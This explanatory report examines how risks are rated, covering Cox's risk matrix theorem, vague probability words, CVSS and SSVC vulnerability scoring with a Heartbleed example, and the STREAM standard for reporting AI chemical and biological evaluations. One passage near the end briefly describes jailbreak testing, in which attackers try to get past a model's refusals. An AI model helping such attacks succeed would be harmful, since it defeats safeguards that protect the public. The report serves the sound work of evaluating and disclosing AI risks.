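Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's minimum requirement for a risk matrix, which is that every risk rated high should exceed every risk rated low. A high cell can therefore never share an edge with a low one. If it did, the curve of equal risk through the middle of that edge would leave part of the low cell above it and part of the high cell below it, so some risks rated low would exceed some rated high.

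Cox added two more conditions. A small rise in both probability and harm should not move a risk straight from low to high, and equal risks should get equal ratings at least at the two extremes. For a three-by-three grid with both scales running evenly from 0 to 1, only one pattern of ratings meets all these conditions. The left column and bottom row are low, the top right cell is high and the other cells are medium. The invented grid has this pattern, and all its high risks exceed its low ones, but it still puts A below B.

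Grids perform worst when severe events are rare and mild ones are common, as one would expect of most AI misuse. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain Cox's argument with a two-by-two grid in which frequency falls steadily as severity rises. Suppose frequency equals 0.75 minus severity, and 0.5 divides low from high on both scales. A hazard at 0.375 on each scale rates low, with a risk (frequency times severity) of about 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 rates medium, with a risk of 0.09. Every hazard rated low on this line is riskier than every one rated medium, so the grid ranks them less accurately than random guessing would.

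Vatanpour and colleagues checked how much this matters in practice, using 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated, at −0.81, and the low category covered a thousandfold range of risk. The matrix still ranked the observed infections correctly. Reversals appeared only when the researchers added artificial cases generated from the trend in their data. They concluded that public health agencies should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to determine them.

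Krisper would replace matrices with fully quantitative methods. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) instead proposes to repair them, with a framework for weather warnings that would avoid perverse results and let forecasters check their warnings against events. Careless design makes the problem worse. JPT's *Risk management*, a review of oil-industry papers, reports that most of the grids examined had illogical colours, including red cells with less risk than some yellow ones. A capability report could use a grid as a summary if it also gave the probability and number of deaths behind each rating, so that readers could multiply the two themselves.

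### Vague words, different evidence and different values

Two people may give the same finding different labels because they attach different meanings to the words, because they have different evidence or draw different conclusions from it, or because they disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

Gale and colleagues gave every participant the same probabilities, so the 4,000-fold gap must come from what participants took "high risk" to mean, from how much risk they would tolerate, or from both. The answers from Kent's board are harder to interpret because its members may also have disagreed about Soviet intentions. The Texas jurors probably differed from the statisticians mainly in their values. Someone who thinks that even a 1% chance of a sexual assault justifies detention will still think so after learning that the dictionary defines "likely" as more than half.

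A coordinator who receives conflicting labels could find the cause by asking each rater for an estimate of expected deaths and a recommended response. Suppose one evaluator calls a model's help with a pathogen "high" and another calls it "medium":

| Estimates of expected deaths | Recommended response | Probable source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both say about 50 a year | Both would delay release | The word |
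| One says 5, the other 500 | Each would delay release above 100 | The evidence |
| Both say about 50 a year | Only one would delay release | Values |

A disagreement can have more than one cause, and each cause has its own remedy. A numerical definition settles what the word means, and would also improve agreement among people who score software flaws or grade AI models. It can't settle a disagreement about evidence, which requires shared test results, further tests or a statement that the estimates differ. If the disagreement is about values, somebody with authority has to decide how many expected deaths justify delaying a useful model. If a standard presents that decision as a technical definition, people who object to it will keep arguing over the label.

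### The case for words

Kent's opponents, whom he called "poets", accused him of giving language false precision. They were partly right, because an estimate of 37 expected deaths a year looks more reliable than "medium", even if whoever made it would not have been surprised by 3 or 300. Kent conceded that many readers would miss a carefully chosen meaning, and he kept "possible" for cases where the evidence doesn't support giving odds.

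Vague phrases can also hide disagreement. Budescu and colleagues note that a vague phrase is compatible with a wide range of probabilities, so experts who disagree can still sign the same statement. This makes a joint report possible, but it also produces what they call an "illusion of communication", in which everyone assumes that others understand the phrase as they do. The North Dakota Supreme Court refused to put a number on "likely" for a different reason. It wanted to prevent "a contest over percentage points" between experts.

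That concern is reasonable, because people can choose numbers to suit their case. *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* surveyed 109 experts who use a common tool for assessing sex offenders' risk of reoffending. Those who usually worked for the defence preferred five-year reoffending rates from ordinary samples, which make the risk look smaller, while those who usually worked for the prosecution preferred ten-year rates from high-risk samples. A developer could likewise choose a short period or a baseline that makes a risk look smaller.

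In an experiment summarised in Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk*, members of the public rated a high-scoring offender as more dangerous when they read a category than when they read reoffending rates. The added alarm is an advantage only if the risk justifies it. For trained readers, a label may add nothing. Hilton and colleagues found that putting words beside numerical probabilities had no effect on forensic clinicians' hypothetical decisions.

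Most of these arguments support admitting imprecision, which a range can do as well as a word. "Between 3 and 300 expected deaths a year" shows the author's uncertainty more clearly than "medium" does. Budescu (2016) recommended that the climate panel print a range beside each phrase and let authors narrow it where the data allow, for example from a default of 60–85% for "likely" to 65–75%. A capability report could do the same for severity, and write "no estimate possible" where the evidence doesn't support even a wide range.

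## How software vulnerabilities are rated: CVSS and SSVC

Computer security teams have used common rating systems for about twenty years, long enough to check how much agreement a shared standard produces. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), the model for the 2024 proposal on AI capabilities, recommends an action instead of giving a score.

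### Scoring Heartbleed

FIRST, a US non-profit that supports incident response teams, maintains CVSS. It released version 4.0 in November 2023, but version 3.1 is easier to follow by hand because a short formula turns the answers to eight questions into a score. Version 3.1 has three groups of metrics. Base metrics, the only compulsory ones, describe the flaw itself. Temporal metrics cover things that change, such as whether attack code is in circulation, and environmental metrics adapt the score to one organisation's systems.

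Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, became public in April 2014. According to the vulnerability database GCVE (2014), a remote attacker could read parts of a server's memory, including private keys, by sending it specially made packets. OpenSSL 1.0.1g fixed the flaw. The answers below come from Inventive HQ's *CVE-2014-0160* (2014), and the values come from *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022).

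| Base metric | Answer for Heartbleed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector: where must the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity: does the attack need special preparation? | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required: does the attacker need an account? | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction: must a victim do something? | None | 0.85 |
| Scope: can the attack cross a security boundary? | Unchanged (no) | Selects the formula |
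| Confidentiality: how much secret information leaks? | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity: can the attacker alter data? | None | 0 |
| Availability: can the attacker shut the system down? | None | 0 |

The first four values measure how easy the flaw is to exploit, and the last three measure the damage:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0)] = 3.595

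base score = 3.887 + 3.595 = 7.482, rounded up to 7.5

Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 to 10.0 critical, so Heartbleed is high. (These bands are unrelated to the "High" and "Critical" thresholds in AI companies' frameworks.)

One different answer can change the label. A rater who thought the leak was only partial would enter 0.22 for confidentiality and get 5.3, which is medium. A change in the scoring rules can also change the label. INCIBE's *CVE-2014-0160* (2014) lists the same flaw, Heartbleed, as 5.0 (medium) under version 2 of CVSS and 7.5 (high) under version 3.

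None of the eight questions is about how many servers have the flaw, so Heartbleed would have scored 7.5 even if only one server had run OpenSSL. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) places the number of customers affected, the money lost and any threat to life outside the system's scope.

### How experts built the scale

In 2014 and 2015, members of the group that maintains CVSS sorted a set of real flaws into five levels of severity, then hired mathematicians to find an equation that would give each flaw a score in the band for its level. The equation for attacks that cross a security boundary raises one term to the fifteenth power, with no explanation in the specification.

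Mell and colleagues tested how well the equation reflects the opinions of the group that made it. Twelve experts from the group compared 66 combinations of answers, which together cover 90% of the flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The official scores differed from the nearest scale that fully agreed with the experts' combined ranking by 0.13 points on average and at most 0.40. The equation therefore does what the group wanted. But the test compared the scores only with expert opinion, and didn't measure whether a flaw scoring 9 does more damage than one scoring 7, or how much more.

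CVSS version 4.0 replaces the equation with a lookup table but still relies on expert ranking. FIRST sorted 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups, and spread the resulting order across the existing severity bands. Although CVSS scores have a decimal place, they therefore only rank flaws, as severity labels do, and nobody can convert them into numbers of deaths or financial losses.

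### How often raters disagree

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest test of rater agreement on version 3.1. The researchers asked 196 people who use CVSS at work, with an average of 6.5 years' experience, to each score four flaws from a set of eight.

The participants often disagreed about basic questions. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker plants code in a web page that runs whenever someone visits. Under the official guidance, the visit counts as user interaction, but only 58% of participants counted it, and the statistical measure of agreement was close to zero. One participant wrote that if you ask ten people about scope, "you get 10 coin tosses". For all five flaws tested, about 60% chose "unchanged" for scope and 40% chose "changed".

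That split can change a flaw's severity label. One of the flaws, in Google's Chrome browser, has an official score of 8.8 (high). A rater who agrees with every official answer except the one on scope would score it 9.6 (critical).

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws they had scored before, mixed with two new ones. Of these participants, 68% changed the severity label of at least one repeated flaw, although the descriptions were the same. Depending on the flaw, 34% to 56% of raters changed the label. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed label, 27 upwards and 24 downwards. Since the raters had not become stricter or more lenient overall, most of the changes look like noise.

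Participants who had used CVSS for longer or attended FIRST's training courses did not give more correct answers. Those who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. The typical assessment took five minutes. One participant admitted to choosing "physical" as the attack vector just to force a low score, so at least some raters decide on the label first and fill in the answers to match.

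Wunder and colleagues chose metrics and flaws that experts had described as contentious, and gave participants less information than they would have at work, so disagreement over ordinary flaws may be less common. Raters at work also often review each other's scores, which should catch some errors. Still, in an earlier study of CVSS version 2 by Holm and Afridi, which the paper summarises, 384 participants rated mostly randomly selected flaws, and 38% of their ratings had a different severity label from the NVD's.

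Experts who examine the same flaw closely can also score it very differently. JFrog's *When "Critical" Loses Context* describes a 2026 flaw in a Java framework that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) scored 9.8 (critical) and the framework's maintainers scored 2.6 (low). *CVSS is dead to us*, by the lead developer of curl, a program for transferring data, describes a similar case. The curl team rated a flaw low, but CISA scored it 9.1. The developer asked CISA to lower the score to 5.3, a figure obtained by trying answers in the CVSS calculator.

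If a flaw is published without details, the NVD assumes the worst case and scores it 10.0. A reader who sees only "critical" therefore can't tell whether analysts found the flaw to be that severe or had no information about it.

Most participants in the 2023 study knew that CVSS scores depend on who calculates them, yet about three-quarters still considered CVSS useful. They valued having a common way to tell customers how severe a flaw is. That is a real benefit, but people will keep using a standard even when its raters often disagree, so a standard's popularity is weak evidence that it works.

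### Severity is not priority

Even perfectly consistent scores would not be enough for a security team to decide what to fix first. A mild flaw that criminals are using against the team's main server is more urgent than a severe one that nobody attacks in software the team barely uses. In a 2018 paper, Jonathan Spring and others at Carnegie Mellon University complained that companies use the base score as a measure of risk, and that its formula has no empirical or theoretical justification. (Spring later co-wrote the study that found the formula close to its makers' opinions.) *Time to Change the CVSS?* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2021) added that the system does not account for context or for consequences for human life, for example when the flaw is in a medical device.

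*Desperately Seeking Severity*, a 2017 slide deck from Carnegie Mellon University, ranks the possible loss as the largest influence on risk, followed by the threat from attackers and then the vulnerability itself. It calls the base score "nearly irrelevant". *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* also objects that scores do not correlate with which flaws attackers exploit. A severity measure doesn't have to predict attacks, but 59% of the participants in the 2023 study said their workplace used CVSS to set priorities.

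FIRST responded in version 4.0 partly by renaming the scores. A score from the base metrics alone is now "CVSS-B", and one that also includes threat and environmental metrics is "CVSS-BTE". The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the base score measures severity, not risk, and that nobody should use it alone. A new threat metric records whether attackers have used the flaw, whether attack code is public, or whether neither has been reported.

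Version 4.0 also addresses two sources of disagreement that the 2023 study identified. It replaces scope with separate questions about damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems. It also divides user interaction into passive and active, and classes most stored cross-site scripting as passive. These changes should reduce disagreement, but the 2023 study covered version 3.1, so it didn't measure their effect.

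The new version relies on each organisation to add the threat and environmental metrics itself, because software makers and databases usually publish only the base score. Version 3.1 already had optional metrics of this kind, but only 55% of the participants used them at work. If an organisation leaves the new ones blank, the calculation uses the worst-case value for each.

Harm to people can now also raise the score, through a safety value in the environmental group. FIRST takes its definitions of harm from an industrial safety standard in which "critical" means one death and "catastrophic" means more than one. The CVSS specification therefore uses "critical" both for a single death and for any score of 9.0 or above.

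### A tree that ends in an action

Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and CISA created SSVC in 2019, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Releases Decision Tree Model to Help Companies Prioritize Vulnerability Patching*. An analyst answers a few questions and follows the branches of a tree to a recommended action. Organisations can write their own trees. The one that CISA (2022) published for US government bodies and critical infrastructure has five decision points:

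| Decision point | What it covers | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Evidence of attacks so far | None, public proof of concept, active |
| Automatable | Whether an attacker could automate the steps from finding targets to breaking in | No, yes |
| Technical impact | Control or information the attacker gains | Partial, total |
| Mission prevalence | How far essential functions depend on the software | Minimal, support, essential |
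| Public well-being impact | Physical, environmental, financial and psychological harm | Minimal, material, irreversible |

The last two combine into a single rating for "mission and well-being". It is high if either has its top value, low if both have their lowest, and medium otherwise. The tree then has 36 branches:

| Exploitation | Automatable | Technical impact | Low mission and well-being | Medium | High |
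|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Partial | Track | Track | Track |
| None | No | Total | Track | Track | Track* |
| None | Yes | Partial | Track | Track | Attend |
| None | Yes | Total | Track | Track | Attend |
| Proof of concept | No | Partial | Track | Track | Track* |
| Proof of concept | No | Total | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Proof of concept | Yes | Partial | Track | Track | Attend |
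| Proof of concept | Yes | Total | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Active | No | Partial | Track | Track | Attend |
| Active | No | Total | Track | Attend | Act |
| Active | Yes | Partial | Attend | Attend | Act |
| Active | Yes | Total | Attend | Act | Act |

"Track" means the organisation can install the fix in its normal update cycle. "Track*" means the same timetable with closer monitoring. "Attend" means supervisors must get involved and the fix must be installed sooner than normal. "Act" means the organisation's leaders must also get involved and the flaw should be fixed as soon as possible.

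In 2025, CISA rated Heartbleed as actively exploited, automatable and having partial technical impact, according to GCVE. The SSVC outcome also depends on who uses the software. A hospital that needs the vulnerable server to treat patients would get Act, while a club with a simple website would get Attend. Before anyone had published or used an attack, the hospital would have got Attend and the club Track. The CVSS base score would have been 7.5 for both organisations at both times.

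Analysts still have to use judgement. CISA defines technical impact as total if a flaw leaks credentials that give an attacker full control of the affected component. Heartbleed could leak whatever was in memory, so another analyst might reasonably choose total instead of partial. That choice changes the outcome from Attend to Act for an organisation with a medium rating, but the hospital's outcome is Act either way. Across the whole tree, two analysts who disagree only about technical impact still reach the same outcome in 11 of 18 cases.

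This tolerance of disagreement is the main advantage of rating by action, since a disagreement matters only if it would change what somebody does. The decision tree also settles questions of value in advance, so analysts don't have to decide for each new flaw how much harm justifies alerting the chief executive. On its *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* page, CISA describes the outcomes as consistent with priorities that analysts have agreed with their leaders.

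SSVC may be more consistent than CVSS in practice, but CISA's guide doesn't report how often raters agree. A fair test would have to account for agreement by chance. Half of the 36 branches end in Track, so two people picking branches at random would agree on the outcome about 35% of the time.

### What carries over to AI capabilities

FIRST requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to include the answers behind it, in a short code called a vector string. Any capability report could copy this immediately by listing separately who could use a capability, for what kind of attack, and how much it would help them. An evaluator who disputed the label could then identify the judgement they thought was wrong. Suffixes like those in version 4.0 could also show whether a label takes safeguards into account.

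SSVC's link between findings and actions is also worth copying, but the actions would have to change. All four outcomes in CISA's tree are timetables for fixing a flaw. Removing a dual-use capability from an AI model, unlike removing Heartbleed from OpenSSL, would make the software less useful. The developer can restrict who uses the model or train it to refuse some requests, but neither measure affects copies that other people have already downloaded. The actions for AI would include limiting access, delaying release and warning DNA synthesis companies.

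A software flaw is also much narrower than a capability. Heartbleed affected particular versions of one program, and every attack on it worked in roughly the same way. An AI's skill at finding software flaws could help a teenager break into a school's network or a government shut down a power grid. One rating can't describe both, so a report would need a separate rating for each important combination of attacker and target.

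CVSS raters must assume that the attacker already has detailed knowledge of the flaw and the target. That makes sense for software, where one expert can write an attack and share it with everyone. If raters made the same assumption for biology, they would leave out most of the uplift that a novice could get from a model.

CISA's tree also relies on past attacks, since every branch that ends in Act requires active exploitation. If an agency used the tree unchanged, a model that could help someone start a pandemic would stay at Attend until someone tried to use it that way. The problem is smaller for cyber capabilities, because companies already detect and report some misuse of their models. For biological weapons, the tree would have to allow Act based on test results alone.

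Neither system has a good way to fill gaps in the evidence. CVSS scorers assume the worst when information is missing, so they would rate every untested capability as critical. For SSVC, CISA tells analysts to make the most reasonable assumption based on past events, but acknowledges that this requires reliable historical evidence, which hardly exists for AI-assisted biological attacks.

Both systems' top categories are also too broad to distinguish between the most serious AI risks. CISA's top value for public well-being, "irreversible", applies once multiple deaths are likely, and the "catastrophic" category that FIRST borrowed starts at two deaths. An attack that killed ten people would get the same value in either system as one that killed ten million, so a scale for AI would need several more levels above the current top values.

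## STREAM: a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations

STREAM, short for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, lists what AI developers should disclose in a model report about each chemical or biological test, so that outsiders can check whether the results support the developer's conclusions. This is similar to the rule that anyone who publishes a CVSS score must include the answers behind it. Tegan McCaslin and seven co-authors published version 1 in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and leading AI companies.

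### Six groups of criteria

Version 1 is written for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. It has 28 criteria:

| Group | Criteria | What the report must include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The kind of attacker and weapon the test concerns, the scores that would show a dangerous capability to be present or absent, and a sample question and answer |
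| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards in place, and what testers did to get the model's best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other test conditions |
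| Baseline performance | 5 | How well people did on the test, who they were and what help they had, or else a reason for leaving people out and another comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The developer's conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, how the model may soon improve, how long staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements |

Each criterion has a minimum and some further requirements for full credit. For the uncertainty of a score, the minimum is to report a measure such as a 95% confidence interval. Full credit also requires reporting how many times testers ran the benchmark. A report gets one point for full credit and half a point for meeting only the minimum. If it leaves out any part of the minimum, it gets nothing for that criterion, however much else it includes.

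The information must appear in the model report itself, so a developer that uses a published benchmark can't rely on readers to look up the expert scores in the original paper. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion. That requirement is sensible because a points total would give every gap the same weight. A report would lose no more points for failing to disclose whether the safeguards were on than for failing to describe the graders, although the first omission could matter far more.

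### What a reader needs in order to judge danger

A score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which threat the test concerns. Anthropic already treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, according to MCNAIR's review of that part of the model's system card. Anthropic's assessment therefore concentrates on whether the model could replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work, so another high score on a test of whether it can help beginners would add almost nothing.

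STREAM also requires developers to explain what conclusions a given score would support. In one of its invented examples, testers decide in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has them, because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than helping with real laboratory work.

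Grading can make a score too high or too low. An answer key that rejects correct answers in unfamiliar units makes a model look less capable than it is. Some developers use another AI model as the grader, and researchers have found that such graders favour models from their own family. Readers therefore need to know which model did the grading and whether anyone compared its marks with those of human experts.

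Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out a model's full ability, such as improving prompts or supplying tools. In STREAM's examples, an imaginary model averages 47% under standard conditions and reaches 64% with extra software, more computing time and the best of five attempts. Imaginary human experts average 62%, so a reader who saw only the 47% figure would conclude the model was well below expert level. The best score from any run also matters because an attacker can ask the same question many times, though a novice may not recognise the best answer.

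A human baseline is only useful if the people taking the test had enough time, suitable tools and a reason to try hard. Otherwise their scores will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is. Comparing a model only with earlier models can make it look less dangerous than it is, because small gains can add up unnoticed, as with the biodesign tool in the 2024 proposal.

The criteria on interpretation make it harder for a developer to move a threshold after seeing the scores. The report must state what results would have led to a higher risk rating and, for full credit, whether the developer had registered those conditions beforehand. It must also estimate how much prompts and tools could improve the model over the next three to six months. For models that anyone can download, the forecast must cover 12 to 24 months, because outsiders will have more opportunity to modify them.

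STREAM's criteria assess only the quality of reporting. A report could get full marks while describing a badly designed test or an extremely dangerous model, and a poor grade is not evidence that a model is dangerous. The criteria also don't require an estimate of deaths or of the probability of an attack. STREAM's example of a good conclusion places a model in the developer's "Medium Risk" category and lists the safeguards this triggers, but doesn't define "medium" as an amount of harm. Full compliance would therefore give readers better evidence for their own estimate of severity, but developers could still mean different things by "medium".

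Uplift studies come closer to actual misuse than benchmarks do, but STREAM offers only provisional advice on reporting them, based on interviews with people who have run such studies. Participants meant to work without AI may use it at home or come across it in search results, which would make the measured uplift too small. Participants who do have the model may not know how to use it well. For example, some don't realise they can upload photographs of their experiments. STREAM advises reporting how the study defined a "novice", what AI training participants received and how the researchers checked that participants followed the rules.

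### Three model reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before the standard, so their developers could not have followed it. The reports were also among the most detailed of their time, so the results probably overstate the quality of reporting across the industry.

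For most of the benchmarks, two of the researchers graded the report separately. All three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote in a few cases, and invited the companies to comment. Only one researcher initially assessed the Gemini report. All three had helped write STREAM but still found that grading required some subjective judgement.

Their paper doesn't report how often they initially agreed, although STREAM requires that figure for tests with human graders. While drafting the standard, McCaslin and colleagues had five people try it on two reports and then clarified the wording. Neither exercise shows whether people new to the standard would agree when grading the same report. CVSS users often disagree when scoring the same software flaw.

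For each criterion, Reed and colleagues recorded the best grade that any benchmark in the three reports achieved. Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one report, 8 were met only in part, and 7 were not met by any.

These figures add up to 23 rather than 28, probably because no single test can be subject to all the criteria. STREAM has three criteria for human graders and three for automated ones, so three don't apply to a test that uses only one kind of grader. It also has three criteria for tests with a human baseline and two for tests without one, so at least two more don't apply. Such a test can therefore be subject to at most 28 − 3 − 2 = 23 criteria. Multiple-choice tests can be subject to fewer, since they may not need graders.

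Each report did worse on its own than the combined figures suggest. The o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part for one benchmark on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for long-form questions on biological risk. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any benchmark, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. Each contained details that the others lacked, so the companies could improve their reports just by copying one another.

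Every report fell short of the same seven criteria, including those on sample questions, elicitation and the evidence that would have changed the conclusion. The Claude report, for example, included a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions". Without a sample, readers can't tell whether the questions required a model to recall facts or to plan. Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks but didn't explain what combination of results would lead to a higher risk rating.

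The answer format of a virology test hid a difference between OpenAI's o3 and its earlier model, o1. The test, used in the o3 report, was made by SecureBio, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models' biological abilities. In the version OpenAI used, the models had to choose one correct answer to each question, and both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires them to identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

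A reader of OpenAI's result would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving problems in a virology laboratory. Scores on the easier format may have reached their ceiling, so that further improvement no longer showed. OpenAI had disclosed the format, but SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report, so OpenAI could hardly have warned readers about the difference. Reports also need to give the format with each score, because o3's 44% on the harder version reflects more ability than its 59% on the easier one.

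The same problem affects one of Reed and colleagues' own comparisons. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When the researchers added human expert scores from other sources, Gemini outperformed the experts on three of the six benchmarks and possibly matched them on the other three. However, the researchers note that the experts took the harder version of the virology test and Gemini took the easier one. This difference makes Gemini look stronger relative to the experts than it should.

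Many companies disclosed much less. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, examined eight developers in late 2025. Meta said it had tested whether Llama 4 could help people plan or carry out attacks with chemical or biological weapons, but gave no methods. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba described no chemical or biological tests at all. The immediate problem with these companies was that they reported little or nothing, and STREAM can't make a developer publish a report.

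### Who may see the results

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some details, because a full account of a biological test could help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information about these tests into tiers by who may see it. An asterisk marks items that may move to another tier depending on the results.

| Tier | Who may see it | Information |
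|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general methods, participants' backgrounds, models tested\*, sample tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\*, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models\*, detailed methods, detailed analysis\*, general techniques for enhancing the model\* |
| 3 | Those who need the information to reduce the risk, such as the developer and security agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model\*, training data, private test sets |

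The tiers largely match STREAM on human baselines, limitations and sample questions, which developers can publish with the dangerous parts removed. They conflict with it on elicitation. To earn full credit under STREAM, a report must publicly describe the prompts, tools and any extra training, while the Frontier Model Forum would keep most of these details within trusted networks. The Forum acknowledges that many experts favour publishing them.

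How much the public learns may also depend on the result. Some experts think a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, so that others can check the claim. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that a developer may publish little beyond the overall risk level if the model crosses a capability threshold. The public would then see the least evidence about the most dangerous models and would have to rely on a label such as "high". This makes it especially important to anchor the label to something concrete, such as a range of expected deaths, which would reveal much less to an attacker than a laboratory protocol would.

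Under STREAM, a developer can leave out a sensitive detail without losing credit if it confirms that it gave the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party vouches for it. For instance, an outside evaluator could confirm that the developer's elicitation followed good practice without revealing the prompts. The value of such an attestation depends on how much the evaluator saw and whether it was free to criticise.

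SecureBio has published rules for its own work that address both points. They build on the AEF-1 Standard, which it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio requests versions of a model without safeguards and states in its public report if its access was inadequate. It accepts no funding that depends on the results. Developers see its reports before publication and can have confidential business information removed, but not poor results. If SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

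SecureBio also publishes its own reports so that nobody takes its findings out of context. By contrast, when Anthropic writes in a system card that METR's tests were "consistent with this assessment", a reader who has only the card must trust Anthropic's summary.

These independent reports include useful details. SecureBio disclosed that it had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with biological content filters disabled, so readers know that its findings came from about a week of access. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, compared with more than 90% for the best performers.

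Outside scrutiny of this kind is still mostly optional. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves much to each company's discretion. Brundage (2026) argues that AI systems receive less rigorous independent scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

### Reporting since version 1

Version 1 was still the latest edition of STREAM in October 2025, and Reed and colleagues left other types of risk to future work. Many of its criteria, such as those on model versions and baselines, would suit cyber tests equally well. Governments have since published broader guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, has written best practices for third-party evaluators. According to the Australian Department of Industry,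 Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the guidance covers repeatable tests scored without direct human judgement, which could include benchmarks in computer security as well as biology.

ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators disclose as much as possible by default, with enough detail for others to judge a test's quality and limits and, where feasible, repeat it. There is no agreed common format yet, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) includes among its open questions what evaluators should share and how flexible report templates should be.

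Some of STREAM's criteria have become less informative as models have improved. SecureBio reports that leading models have surpassed its human-expert baselines, and GPT-5.5 beat every expert score on its tests of biological knowledge. An expert-level threshold can no longer rule out danger for such models. STREAM allows developers to omit a human baseline when models are far above it, but they then need another way to explain what a score means. Harder practical tasks and uplift studies could provide one.

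The comparison below applies some of STREAM's criteria to a recent report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). It covers the card's jailbreak tests, in which attackers try to get past a model's refusals, and its main conclusion about cyber capabilities. The jailbreak tests include biological prompts but measure resistance to misuse rather than knowledge, so they fall outside STREAM's formal scope.

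| STREAM criterion | What OpenAI reports | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards during testing | Attackers faced the model without the additional safeguards that protect the public version | Clear about which layer of protection the test measures |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence intervals for the fixed set of jailbreak prompts | Meets the minimum; full credit also requires the number of runs |
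| Model versions | Scores for older models may come from later versions than those tested at launch | A useful warning against comparing the scores with older system cards |
| Conclusion and its effect | Astra reaches the "Critical" level for cyber capability, so OpenAI tightened its security and monitoring | Meets the minimum, if applied to cyber |

The card also includes a dated log of changes, which none of STREAM's 28 criteria requires. On 22 September, OpenAI logged a correction to Astra's scores on a health benchmark, made because of a mistake in the test settings. The same kind of mistake in a biological test could make a dangerous model look safe. A common standard should require such a log, and anyone who received the original report should also get the correction, since they may already have acted on the wrong score.

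## "High" and "Critical" in the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra's cyber capability comes from a policy document that sets out in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to develop or release without special safeguards. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar documents. All three use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do or help someone do. The companies share some terms, but Google DeepMind's "Critical" is closer to OpenAI's "High" than to its "Critical", at least for biological weapons.

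### OpenAI's levels since 2023

Under its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI graded each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical. It graded every model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or lower.

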